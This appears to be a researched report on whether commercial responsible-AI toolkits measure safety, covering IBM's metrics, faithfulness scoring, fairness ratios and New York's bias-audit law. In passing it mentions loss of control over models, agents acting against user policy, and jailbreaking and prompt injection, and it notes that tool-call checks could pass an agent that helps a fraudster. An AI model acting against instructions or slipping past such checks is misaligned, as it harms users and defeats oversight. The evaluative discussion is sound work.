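# Do Commercial Responsible-AI Toolkits Measure Anything That Matters for Safety?

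## What the products are and what measuring safety would mean

A responsible-AI toolkit is off-the-shelf software, sold or given away by a vendor, that tests, explains, monitors or documents AI systems, such as a model that ranks job applicants or a chatbot on a bank's website. It usually summarises some aspect of the system as a number, a chart or a completed record. Large technology companies and specialised startups both make such software, and by 2026 it had become a distinct market, with analysts, acquisitions and vendor rankings. Vendors describe their toolkits in terms of trust, responsibility and safety, but the software usually computes something much narrower than those words suggest, and how much narrower depends on the product.

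### Four kinds of product

The simplest kind is a library, free code that a data scientist calls from their own program. A well-known example is AI Fairness 360, which IBM released as open source. According to *AI Fairness 360 (AIF360)*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, the package contains metrics that test datasets and models for bias, explanations of those metrics, and algorithms that try to reduce the bias. The user supplies records of people, the groups they belong to and the decisions a model made about them, then picks a metric and gets a number back. IBM warns that it "may be confusing" to work out which metrics and algorithms suit a given use. Other libraries produce explanations, often as feature attributions, which give each input, such as income or length of employment, a number for its share in one prediction.

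Monitoring services check models after launch, because models trained on older data become less accurate when customer habits or the economy change. Fiddler AI sells software that detects falls in accuracy by comparing a model's predictions with actual outcomes. This works only where outcomes are available, and for many decisions they arrive late or never (nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan). Monitoring services therefore also track measures that don't require outcomes. DataRobot, a competitor, lists response times, throughput, error rates and drift, which is change over time in a model's input data or predictions. Fiddler has since extended its software to agents, AI programs that take actions on a user's behalf. It now records what agents do and screens text for listed risks, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Announces Fiddler AI Collaboration to Monitor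 Agent Activity* (2026).

All an evaluator does is grade the text that a chatbot or agent writes. Microsoft offers a set of evaluators in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. A developer collects prompts and the application's responses. For content such as violence or self-harm, a language model hosted by Microsoft gives each response a severity score from 0 to 7, and by default a score of 3 or lower passes. The main metric is the defect rate, the percentage of test responses that the evaluator marks as harmful or otherwise undesired.

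A governance platform keeps an organisation's inventory of AI systems, with their risks, approvals, test results and controls (rules, checks or procedures that the organisation says it applies to reduce risks). It need not test anything itself. Credo AI, which sells such a platform, describes governance in its marketing page *AI Governance finally has a Magic Quadrant* as a central register of every model, application and agent, a mapping to laws and standards such as the EU AI Act, and "audit-ready reporting". Credo AI says openly that the audience is the board, regulators and auditors, and it leaves defence against attackers to separate security software with a different owner. Some platforms, including IBM's watsonx.governance, also compute long lists of metrics, so the line between platforms and testing tools is blurry.

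### Who buys them, and why

Data scientists and engineers use the libraries, monitors and evaluators. Governance platforms are sold to people in risk, compliance and data management, and regulation creates much of the demand. In *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), the research firm Gartner advised buyers to look for tools that collect the documentation "regulators now expect", and projected that effective governance technology could cut regulatory expenses by 20%. Suppliers also seem to see regulation as a source of demand. The data-management company Collibra bought a Munich startup in October 2026 to automate compliance with the EU AI Act, as Stan (2026) reported in *Collibra acquires Munich's trail ML to automate AI governance*.

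Spending on AI governance is still small, and the estimates are a little uncertain. In February, Gartner forecast that it would reach $492 million in 2026. In August, Gartner (2026) forecast $275 million for AI governance platforms in the same year, rising to $462 million in 2027. The two forecasts may cover different products, since the August figure is part of a wider market for "securing AI". Companies are spending larger sums to acquire monitoring firms. Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, agreed in August 2026 to buy the monitoring firm Arize for $915 million (Whiting, 2026, *Dynatrace Boosts Its AI Observability Portfolio With Arize Acquisition*). That is more than three times Gartner's August forecast for governance platform spending in 2026. The security company CrowdStrike plans to buy Fiddler and a second startup for a reported $495 million (Deutscher,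 2026, *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*).

Gartner published its first Magic Quadrant for governance platforms in June 2026. A Magic Quadrant is a chart that ranks the vendors in a software category, and corporate buyers often start their shortlists from one. This one covers 13 vendors, including OneTrust, which has reproduced the chart. IBM is placed highest and furthest to the right, and the other "Leaders" are ServiceNow and Truyo. Gartner was less positive about the field than the vendors were in their announcements. According to Holistic AI, the only "Challenger", Gartner counted over 100 vendors in a "nascent" market where "few products meet the comprehensive needs" of the people in charge of AI governance at large companies.

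The chart rates vendors on two axes, ability to execute and completeness of vision. A companion study, Gartner's *Critical Capabilities for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), scores the products themselves on 13 capabilities, including discovery and registry, policy management, evidence collection, workflow and approvals, audit trail, ease of implementation, and a "business-friendly" user experience. Judging by their names, none of them is the ability to detect that a model is dangerous. "Dynamic risk scoring" comes closest, but it isn't clear from the name whether the scores are accurate.

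There is less evidence that the products reduce harm than the market's confidence would suggest. Gartner's February publication cites a survey of 360 organisations in which those with a governance platform were 3.4 times as likely to achieve "high effectiveness in AI governance". But firms that take governance seriously are presumably also the firms that buy platforms, and effective governance is a different outcome from fewer people hurt. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 226 tools from the research literature, including many that nobody sells. Only 36.3% came with any sign that their creators had checked whether they were usable or effective, and even a hypothetical case study counted as a check. Kaye and Dixon (2023), in *Risky Analysis*, worried that unevaluated tools create "a false sense of confidence". Critics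 use the term "safety theater" for visible activity that reassures people more than its effect on risk justifies. Some also argue that toolkits cause displacement, meaning that using one leads an organisation to do less of the evaluation that would find serious problems.

### Three meanings of safety

Part of the quarrel over these products comes from people using one word for three different worries.

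One worry is decision harm, in which a model helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a hospital bed and misjudges people, perhaps one group more than others. Kuehnert and colleagues mention three men in the United States whom police wrongfully arrested because of faulty facial recognition. The harm comes from the decision, and a model doesn't need to be especially capable to cause it. Fairness libraries address this worry.

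Product harm is harm that a deployed system causes, through what it says or does, to its users or other people its actions affect. In another of Kuehnert and colleagues' examples, New York City's chatbot encouraged businesses to break the law. Foundry's evaluators check for this kind of harm, including violent, sexual and hateful text, copyrighted material, insecure code and leaks of sensitive data.

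Highly capable systems can also cause severe harm, either because someone misuses them or because they act against instructions. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) tracks five capabilities related to this risk: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive cyberoperations; advanced autonomy; loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model; and manipulation of human behaviour or beliefs at scale.

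The framework is a useful comparison because Microsoft also sells the Foundry evaluators. The framework's tests are quite different from scoring a batch of an application's answers for violent language. Microsoft first runs its most advanced models through benchmarks of general ability, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, as an early warning. It does this during training, after training and again before release. If a model shows frontier-level ability, testers assess it more deeply, trying to draw out its most dangerous performance by fine-tuning it, improving its prompts or connecting it to tools. Each capability gets a rating of low, medium, high or critical, and a high or critical rating means further review and safeguards before deployment.

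Bias mostly falls outside the framework. Microsoft assigns it to a broader governance programme, so the company has at least two separate testing processes, and it expects businesses that build on a model to do further evaluation. This division of labour seems sensible, and it becomes misleading only when someone treats a result from one process as evidence about what another process tests.

Good results on a toolkit's metrics can coexist with serious safety failures. A hiring model may satisfy whichever fairness metric its owner chose while a chatbot from the same company gives a distressed teenager instructions for self-harm. A model able to help someone build a nerve agent may be consistently polite, and its defect rate will stay near zero if the test prompts cover only everyday topics such as difficult coworkers. The toolkits do overlap slightly with safety measurement. Foundry has a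 preview evaluator that checks whether an agent took actions its user's policy prohibits, which is a limited test for acting against instructions, but it covers only the prohibitions written into that policy.

### From a construct to a number

Nobody can measure safety directly. Social scientists have long had the same problem with intelligence and social class, and Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought their vocabulary into computing. A construct is the thing one wants to know about but can't observe, such as fairness or safety. A proxy is the quantity one computes to stand for it. Construct validity is how well the proxy tracks the construct, and Jacobs and Wallach insist that this is a matter of degree.

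Height is a good first example because a ruler does measure it, more or less. Each reading equals the true height plus an error, ĥ = h + ε, and the mean of many readings approaches h if the errors average to zero. They don't on dating websites, where both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more, so the average of thousands of profiles is very precise but too high.

Income is the easiest proxy for a person's social and economic position. Careful measurement can nearly eliminate error in the income figure, but an artist with a large fortune and small earnings will still rank near the bottom. Repeating the measurement cannot correct this, because the error comes from using income to represent social and economic position.

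Repeating a measurement tests its reliability, meaning whether similar inputs give similar answers. Failing this test is a bad sign, as in a case recounted by Jacobs and Wallach involving Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher with over 26 years' experience. A model based on pupils' test scores gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Consistent scores are weaker evidence that a measure is good. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, points out that a benchmark can return the same score every time while covering too little of the construct it is meant to measure. Agreement between tools can also mislead. Two scores of a defendant's risk of reoffending will tend to agree if both treat arrests as crimes, even when some of those arrests were false.

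People who build AI tests have a mixed record on this. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and the reviewers give "harmlessness" as an example of a contested term. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. The reviewers also show how a respectable test can mislead, using the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its questions have numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so a model's score on them would not predict its performance with large numbers.

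These are academic benchmarks published up to 2024, and a commercial evaluator could be better or worse. But some commercial evaluations use academic materials. For a public leaderboard of models, Microsoft takes prompts from HarmBench, an academic collection of harmful requests, and uses the share of attacks that succeed "to proxy model safety". It concedes on the same page that no single open-source benchmark can represent the full spectrum of model safety.

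### Four questions to ask of a score

What quantity does the software compute? What do people conclude from it? Would the quantity change if the danger were present? What decision depends on it?

A case from American healthcare, which Jacobs and Wallach take from a study by Obermeyer and colleagues, shows how to apply the questions. Health systems use software to decide which patients to enrol in programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. The software predicts each patient's future cost of care from past costs, and its users take the prediction to show who needs care most. The danger is that a very sick person gets passed over. Their predicted cost may not rise at all, because someone with poor access to doctors receives little treatment and has small bills, however ill they are.

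Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black and white patients with comparable predicted costs differed in health, and that only 18% of the patients selected for enrolment under one such model were Black. Checking how accurately the software predicted costs would not have revealed the problem, because costs were the wrong thing to predict. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with patients' actual health, which the model had left out.

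## IBM watsonx.governance: the metrics a governance platform computes

IBM's watsonx.governance, the platform Gartner placed highest in its chart, is a convenient first case because IBM publishes a list of the metrics it computes. The list, *Evaluation metrics*, has 88 entries. Some are for conventional machine-learning models, which turn a record such as a loan application into a prediction, and others are for generative AI, which writes text. The inputs a group of metrics needs largely determine what it can detect.

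| Group | Examples | What the software needs | Harm it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model health | Number of requests, response time | Records of traffic | None directly |
| Drift | Change in inputs, estimated fall in accuracy | Live data and a baseline, such as the training data | Decision harm |
| Fairness | Disparate impact, difference in false positive rates | Decisions and group membership, plus true outcomes for error rates | Decision harm |
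| Prediction quality | Accuracy, precision | Predictions and true outcomes | Decision harm |
| Generative quality | ROUGE, faithfulness | Generated text, often with a reference answer or source document | Product harm, if a wrong answer can hurt someone |
| Data safety | HAP, PII | Text going into or out of the model | Product harm |
| Explainability | SHAP, LIME | The model and a prediction to explain | Decision harm, indirectly |

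None of these groups addresses severe harm from highly capable systems.

### From server traffic to swear words

The ten model health metrics count requests, users and tokens (the words or word fragments a language model processes), and measure how long the model takes to respond. A fuller version of IBM's *Evaluation metrics* explains that they are on by default for models in production. Engineers need these numbers to keep a service running. But the list puts speed alongside bias, and a model can respond quickly while wrongly rejecting every applicant over 50. A company could truthfully tell its board that it tracks ten governance metrics on a model even if all ten measure only traffic and response times.

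Each of the ten fairness metrics should compare a monitored group, such as women, with a reference group. They include the impact ratio, which IBM calls disparate impact, and several differences in error rates. A model usually can't satisfy all of them at once. For generative AI, IBM supports the metrics only where the model sorts text into categories, so they can't show whether a chatbot gives one group worse advice.

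IBM's documentation defines some metrics carelessly. Five of the metrics with "difference" in their names are defined without one. IBM defines "error rate difference", for instance, as the percentage of transactions that the model scores incorrectly, with no comparison between groups. Among the prediction quality metrics, it defines the true positive rate in exactly the same words as precision. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, whereas the true positive rate is the share of real cases that the model finds. A cancer model that flags 10 of 100 tumours and nothing else has a precision of 100% and a true positive rate of 10%. The software presumably calculates both correctly, but a compliance officer who relied on the documentation could badly misread the result.

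Many of the generative quality metrics compare text with a reference answer. ROUGE, for example, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary. IBM warns in its developer guide *Result Evaluation* (2024) that such overlap may not capture meaning. Other metrics in the group score readability, repetition, or how well a search step ranks documents. These metrics can help improve a product, but most have little to do with whether it could hurt anyone.

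Only one group of metrics, "data safety", has "safety" in its name. It contains two metrics. HAP detects hate, abuse and profanity, and PII detects personally identifiable information. Both are useful to a bank that wants to know if its chatbot insults customers or reveals their details. HAP also flags messages from customers who swear at the chatbot. But neither metric would flag a polite answer that recommends a fatal dose of a medicine. "Data safety" is perhaps a fair name for what the two metrics detect, but executives who see it on a summary slide may think it covers much more.

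### What drift monitoring catches

Drift monitoring seems more likely to catch dangerous failures. The software compares live data with a baseline. Feature drift measures change in the distribution of a model's important inputs, and output drift measures change in the model's confidence. Model quality drift compares accuracy in training with what IBM describes as an estimate of accuracy in use. An estimate makes sense because the true outcomes may not be known for months.

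Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will deteriorate, and its laboratory switches glucose readings from milligrams per decilitre to millimoles per litre. A normal reading drops overnight from about 90 to 5. The model keeps producing risk scores, and staff may not discover for days that they are wrong. Feature drift would jump almost at once. A safety metric should change like this when a danger appears, and it should lead to an obvious decision, which here is to stop relying on the model until someone fixes the input. Once outcomes arrive, the prediction quality metrics can confirm the damage.

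The case for drift monitoring rests mainly on this mechanism. IBM's list doesn't include figures on how often its monitors catch such failures or raise false alarms. Some false alarms are inevitable, because a bank that opens branches in a new region will see its applicants change even if the model still works well.

Drift monitoring also can't detect a harm that was there from the start. The American healthcare software that used cost as a proxy for need would have shown no drift, because it underestimated the needs of sick patients with small bills from its first day. For language models, IBM offers embedding drift, the percentage of records that are outliers compared with the baseline. An embedding is a list of numbers representing a text, and texts with similar content get similar numbers. Many unusual prompts might raise this percentage, but one dangerous conversation among 10,000 would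 raise it by at most 0.01 percentage points.

### Faithfulness as word overlap

Many companies want a chatbot to answer from their own documents. To do this, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) software retrieves passages that seem relevant and passes them to a language model with the user's question. The faithfulness metric should measure whether the answer sticks to those passages. *IBM’s answer to governing AI Agents* (Plowden, 2025), a preview of new features, described it as the extent to which a model "stays true" to the retrieved passages, without inventing or distorting anything. A hospital that saw a high score would naturally conclude that its chatbot was passing on its medical advice correctly.

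The software may compute something much cruder. IBM's *Faithfulness Metric*, part of the documentation for its programmers' software kit, lists four methods. The default is token_k_precision, with a default threshold of 0.7. The alternatives are sentence similarity, an LLM judge (a language model that grades another system's output) and Granite Guardian, an IBM model trained to detect risks in text.

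IBM's page doesn't define that method. Its name matches K-Precision, a metric that researchers at Mila, McGill University and ServiceNow proposed in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023), and the two are very probably the same. K-Precision is the share of tokens in the answer that also appear in the source:

K-Precision = answer tokens that appear in the source ÷ all answer tokens

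The faithfulness score does not depend on word order or grammar. IBM's list also includes "coverage", the percentage of output text that also appears in the input, which is close to the same quantity. "Coverage" is a more neutral name for measuring copying, because "faithfulness" sounds like an assurance that the answer is right.

The metric can rank a dangerous answer above a correct one. If the source reads "Do not take this drug with alcohol", the answer "Take this drug with alcohol" scores 5/5 = 1.0, the best possible, because all five of its tokens appear in the source (counting each word as a token and ignoring capitals). That advice could kill someone, and it would also pass both data safety checks. The correct answer "Avoid drinking while on this medication" scores 1/6, or about 0.17, because only "this" appears in the source, so it fails the 0.7 threshold.

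K-Precision has some merit. Its creators had people judge 544 answers and checked how closely automatic scores agreed with them. On a scale where 100 is perfect correlation, K-Precision reached 49.8, compared with 55.0 for a GPT-4 judge and only 23.9 for a GPT-3.5 judge. It also takes little compute, since it needs no second model, and it catches some made-up answers. When one model was asked when graphite replaced lead in pencils, it answered "1835", a date that wasn't in the passage. K-Precision would score that answer zero.

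But the judges marked another 9% of answers as only partly supported, and those tended to reuse the passage's wording with small changes to the facts, which is the kind of error word overlap is worst at catching. The 2023 paper recommended K-Precision as a baseline for developing more robust metrics. Language models have become much better since then, so the comparison in which counting words looked competitive with an LLM judge is out of date.

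Even if every statement were checked perfectly, the formula would still not penalise omissions. "Take this drug" is a fragment of the warning and also scores 1.0. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) found the same problem in tests of recent models. In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 had the highest precision, 0.89, but mentioned only 46% of the facts that mattered, and it came last once the score accounted for omissions.

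### How well the alternatives work

Sentence similarity, the second method in IBM's kit, turns texts into embeddings and measures how close they are. It can recognise a paraphrase but is known to handle negation poorly. In *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), most of the general-purpose embedding models tested failed a simple negation example. One of them, e5-base-v2, gave a similarity score of 0.94 to the pair of sentences that should have been closer and 0.97 to the pair that should have been further apart.

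Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a working system that used embeddings to check whether a rewritten instruction still meant the same thing. The system caught none of 56 changes that broke the meaning. One of them turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness, and the two versions had a similarity of 0.96. All 56 scored at least 0.83. IBM's sample code for its own similarity method sets the threshold at 0.5, so all 56 would pass if IBM's model scored them similarly. It might not, because Frias tested a different product on small sets of sentences. The best embedding models also did fairly well when Frias controlled for shared wording, rating a faithful rewording above a reversal roughly 79 to 90% of the time.

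The other two methods are considerably better. Researchers often test them on LLM-AggreFact, a set of claims and source documents in which people have labelled each claim as supported or unsupported. The usual score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so guessing gets about 50%. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 76.5% for Granite Guardian 3.3, slightly above GPT-4o as a judge (75.9%) and slightly below Claude 3.5 Sonnet (77.2%). This is good for a small model. In *Granite Guardian* (2024), an earlier version came second on a different set of tests, behind a model trained specifically for this task.

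The choice of judge matters too. IBM's sample code uses a general-purpose Granite model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Bergeron and colleagues don't report a score for that model, but Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model of the same size, scored only 70.3%.

Checkers have improved only a little since. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report a score of 79.5% for their own system in November 2026, level with the best on the public leaderboard. They work for a company that is developing a checker, but their less flattering results are more useful here. Two commercial models they tested accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. If a chatbot made 1,000 claims and 100 were unsupported, a checker with those rates would miss 33 of the 100 and wrongly flag 99 of the 900 supported claims. On ExpertQA, one part of the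 benchmark, the leading systems all score around 60%, not far above guessing.

So even IBM's better methods give a noisy signal, though they could still be useful to a team that reads the flagged answers. A faithfulness score of 0.9 from any of them is far from a guarantee that nine in ten answers are safe to follow.

It can also be hard to tell which method produced a score. IBM says in its metric list that answer quality metrics, including faithfulness, come from small models it has fine-tuned or from LLM judges. IBM's *Faithfulness evaluation metric*, a page from May 2025, mentions LLM judges, but the sample code in IBM's *Evaluate metrics*, updated the same day, computes faithfulness with token_k_precision. IBM explains elsewhere that users who want an LLM judge must add one when they configure an evaluation. The faithfulness page also gives a lower threshold of 0. If that is the default,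 no score can trigger an alert.

These differences may simply reflect a large product with separate interfaces for programmers and web users. They still matter to readers of a governance report, because the same label can refer to a word count or a language model's judgement. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* gives another definition of faithfulness, the share of claims in the answer that the source supports. "Take this drug with alcohol" contains one claim, which the source contradicts, so under this definition its faithfulness falls from 1.0 to 0.

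### Agents and the Model Risk Evaluation Engine

IBM has extended watsonx.governance to agents, whose mistakes can do damage directly. In March 2025, Plowden announced a preview that would help organisations confirm that agents "are acting appropriately" and spot early warning signs. The three metrics in the announcement, context relevance, faithfulness and answer relevance, were designed for systems that answer questions from documents, and none of them evaluates an agent's actions. According to IBM's *Context Relevance Metric*, context relevance also defaults to a token-based method in the software kit, token_precision, so two of the three metrics may only count words unless the user changes the method.

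The kit also has a metric for agents' actions. An agent acts by calling tools, which are functions that might check the weather or send a payment. IBM's *Tool Call Relevance Metric* uses an LLM judge to assess whether a call carries out the user's immediate request and is the right next step, given the other tools available. This should catch an agent that fetches a share price when asked about rain, and perhaps one that sends a payment nobody requested. But because the standard is the user's request, an agent that competently helped a fraudster could score very well. A series of calls that each look sensible but together do harm might also pass.

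IBM's *Keyword inclusion evaluation metric* (2025) refers programmers to a notebook for computing adversarial robustness, meaning how well a model withstands hostile prompts, and the risk that the model will leak its hidden instructions. These attack tests are outside the main list, so customers have to look for them, but they are closer to safety testing than anything in it.

The Model Risk Evaluation Engine is IBM's most direct attempt to measure a language model's risks before a company adopts it. *IBM enhances the capabilities of watsonx.governance with the new Model Risk Evaluation*, by Cassagnol and Hind, describes how the engine fits into the approval process. Staff use questionnaires to identify which risks in IBM's AI Risk Atlas, a catalogue of possible risks, apply to the model and its intended use. They then assess each one before and after accounting for the company's controls.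 The engine supports this assessment by computing metrics for a defined set of risks from the atlas. Cassagnol and Hind discuss risks including toxic output, hallucination, jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) and prompt injection (slipping instructions into the text it reads).

Customers can add their own risks, datasets and scoring functions to the engine, so a bank with a capable testing team could run a demanding evaluation, while other banks would depend on what IBM supplies. The engine evaluates the underlying model, so it can miss failures that appear only after a company connects that model to its own documents and tools. One of the questionnaires covers risks from combining a model with a particular use, but answering it is a weak substitute for testing the finished system.

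The results go into the governance console or a PDF report, where staff can compare models and choose one that suits the organisation's "risk tolerance". The process that Cassagnol and Hind describe does not automatically block a model with poor results. The results feed into a self-assessment, and the company that wants to use the model decides how much risk is acceptable.

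## The four-fifths rule in AI Fairness 360 and New York's bias audits

IBM's list of fairness metrics includes the impact ratio, also called "disparate impact". Its conventional pass mark of 0.8 comes from American employment law. Programmers copied the ratio and the pass mark into free fairness software, and New York City later required employers to publish the ratio for their automated hiring tools.

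The ratio compares selection rates, meaning the share of each group's applicants who get through a stage of hiring:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

If an employer advances 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75.

### A rule of thumb for regulators

The threshold dates from 1978, when federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of "adverse impact". The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces many federal laws against workplace discrimination, has called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits*. An employer can fail it without breaking the law. The guidelines also explain how to show that a test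 with an adverse impact is related to the job, so a fire department might be able to defend a strength test that more women than men fail.

Under the wider legal concept of disparate impact, an employer can be liable for a practice that disproportionately excludes a group even if nobody meant to discriminate. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) describes what a court has to settle before it reaches that finding. The court needs a suitable comparison population, which for women firefighters in Brooklyn could be the women of Brooklyn or of the whole city. It also needs an appropriate statistical test and a causal link between the practice and the disparity. The employer can then argue that the practice is a business necessity, and the outcome may depend on whether a less discriminatory alternative would work. Courts give more weight to statistical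 significance than to the four-fifths rule, and a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact.

### From the guideline to a library

Computer scientists turned the rule of thumb into a definition. Watkins and colleagues trace the change to *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*, a 2015 paper by Feldman and colleagues, in which a dataset has disparate impact if

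Pr(yes | minority group) ÷ Pr(yes | majority group) ≤ 0.8

Pr(yes | group) is the proportion of the group that gets the favourable decision. The formula applies to any yes-or-no decision, including loans and hospital beds, and leaves out the employer's defence. It also divides by the majority group's selection rate, which may not be the highest. If an employer selects 50% of a minority and 30% of the majority, the formula gives 1.67 and the data pass. Under the 1978 guideline, the divisor is the highest rate, so the result is 0.6.

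Results also depend on which outcome the user counts as "yes". Suppose a company advances 98% of women and 99% of men. The ratio of selection rates is 0.99, close to parity, but the company rejects women twice as often as men (2% against 1%).

AI Fairness 360, the IBM library described earlier, helped spread the metric. Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018) wrote in *AI Fairness 360* that they wanted to move fairness algorithms from research into industry. By 2022 the library had over 71 bias metrics and nine algorithms for reducing bias, according to *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), and Watkins and colleagues counted almost 179,000 downloads. One of IBM's tutorials, which uses data on medical spending, says that a value equivalent to a ratio above 0.8 is "typically desired for classifier predictions to be fair". (The tutorial takes the smaller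 of the ratio and its inverse, which fixes the problem with the majority group.) But the 1978 guideline is about hiring, and there is no obvious reason why 0.8 should be the right threshold for medical care.

The library also includes Feldman and colleagues' repair algorithm, the disparate impact remover, which edits a model's training data. It changes the values of each input, such as a test score, so that both groups have the same distribution and everyone keeps their rank within their own group. If the best man scored 90 and the best woman 80, a full repair gives them the same score, then does the same for the second-best man and woman, and so on. The model can no longer use the score to tell men from women, so their selection rates should move closer together. Users can also choose a partial repair.

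This may be reasonable if the test is unfair to women, but the algorithm cannot determine whether it is, or whether the test is relevant to the job. Watkins and colleagues object that the technique encourages people to think they have removed discrimination once the ratio passes. The technique could also create a legal problem, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust employment test scores by race or sex.

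Some other toolkits went further than IBM's. Aequitas, a free library, applied the same four-fifths range to false positive rates, which the 1978 rule doesn't cover. Audit-AI, from the hiring company pymetrics, described 0.8 as a "legal requirement". Watkins and colleagues praise Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, for avoiding the name "disparate impact" and not suggesting a threshold. But they also found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, couldn't find one, and took 0.8 from AI Fairness 360 instead.

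Their argument about the name is convincing. A compliance officer who reads "disparate impact: pass" could easily believe that a lawyer would agree. But they go a little too far in calling the metric irrelevant to a legal finding. They accept that regulators short of resources use the four-fifths rule outside court, and cases often start with a regulator's interest. Some toolkits also encourage people to use the rule outside the United States, where it has even less legal standing. Kaye and Dixon's *Risky Analysis* raises this problem too.

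### Federal enforcement in 2026

Federal agencies are now retreating from disparate impact enforcement. AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action* reports that the EEOC's enforcement plan for 2025 to 2029 shifts priority from disparate impact to disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their group. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate impact cases in August 2026.

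The 1978 guidelines may not last much longer either. In its published agenda, the EEOC projected that it would issue a final rule rescinding its interpretive portions of the guidelines in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The EEOC has sent the proposal to the White House for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*), but no final rule seems to have appeared by early December. Other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines.

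Disparate impact is still part of Title VII, the main federal statute on job discrimination, so workers can bring their own cases, but the government may make those cases harder to win. In an opinion, the Justice Department says that selection procedures are "presumptively job-related". Former leaders of the equal employment agencies replied that many years of Supreme Court decisions support enforcing the statute as written, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*.

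States are moving the other way. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) explains that since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. So employers still have legal reasons to calculate impact ratios, whatever happens to the guideline that made 0.8 the usual threshold.

### Three examples

The ratio doesn't reflect how many people it describes. Suppose a tool selects 2 of 4 women and 3 of 4 men. The selection rates are 50% and 75%, so the ratio is 0.67 and the tool fails the 0.8 threshold. Selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. But with only five places to fill, any method would fail, even a random draw, because the most even split possible gives 0.67.

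Suppose a tool selects 4,100 of 10,000 women and 5,000 of 10,000 men. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.41/0.50 = 0.82, so the tool passes. But chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap of nine percentage points, which is nearly 13 times its standard error (a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance). Statisticians usually treat a gap of about two standard errors as significant. If the tool had selected women at the same rate as men, it would have selected another 900 women.

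A significance test would have separated these two cases correctly, which helps explain why courts prefer such tests. But with millions of applicants, a gap of a tenth of a percentage point can be statistically significant and make little practical difference. An auditor should report the size of the gap, the number of people affected and the uncertainty together.

Neither kind of test would detect that a tool is useless. Software that ignored applications and advanced each person with a probability of 30% would have an expected selection rate of 30% for every group, so with enough applicants every impact ratio would be close to 1. A hospital could use this software to choose nurses and get an almost perfect fairness result while turning away about 70% of its best candidates. A tool that did measure nursing skill might well have a worse impact ratio.

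### Fairness gerrymandering

A tool can also pass on race and pass on sex while failing people who belong to a particular combination of the two. Computer scientists call this fairness gerrymandering, by analogy with drawing electoral districts to get a chosen result, although nobody has to do it on purpose. Here is an example with 100 applicants in each combination:

| Group | Selected | Impact ratio |
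|---|---|---|
| Black women | 35 of 100 | 0.70 |
| Black men | 50 of 100 | 1.00 |
| White women | 50 of 100 | 1.00 |
| White men | 45 of 100 | 0.90 |

The tool selects 85 of 200 Black applicants and 95 of 200 white applicants, a ratio of 0.89. It also selects 85 of 200 women and 95 of 200 men, which gives the same ratio. An auditor who checked race and sex separately would pass the tool, even though it selects Black women at 70% of the rate for Black men or white women.

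Checking combinations solves this only for the combinations someone thinks to check. Two sexes, seven racial categories and five age bands make 70 groups, many of which will have too few applicants for the ratio to be informative.

### What New York requires

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. The city council passed it in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor test it every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. Penalties go up to $1,500 per violation per day.

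If the tool selects people or sorts them into categories, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If it gives scores, the auditor uses the proportion of each group scoring above the whole sample's median instead of the selection rate. The auditor does this for each sex, each race and every combination of the two, using the categories in the EEO-1, a federal workforce report that large employers file. The audit should therefore catch the gerrymandering in the table above. (In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing the EEO-1, which would leave the city's rules referring to an abolished form.) The auditor must also report how many applicants are missing from the calculation because their race or sex is unknown.

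Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, though the published ratio might be used as evidence in a lawsuit under another law.

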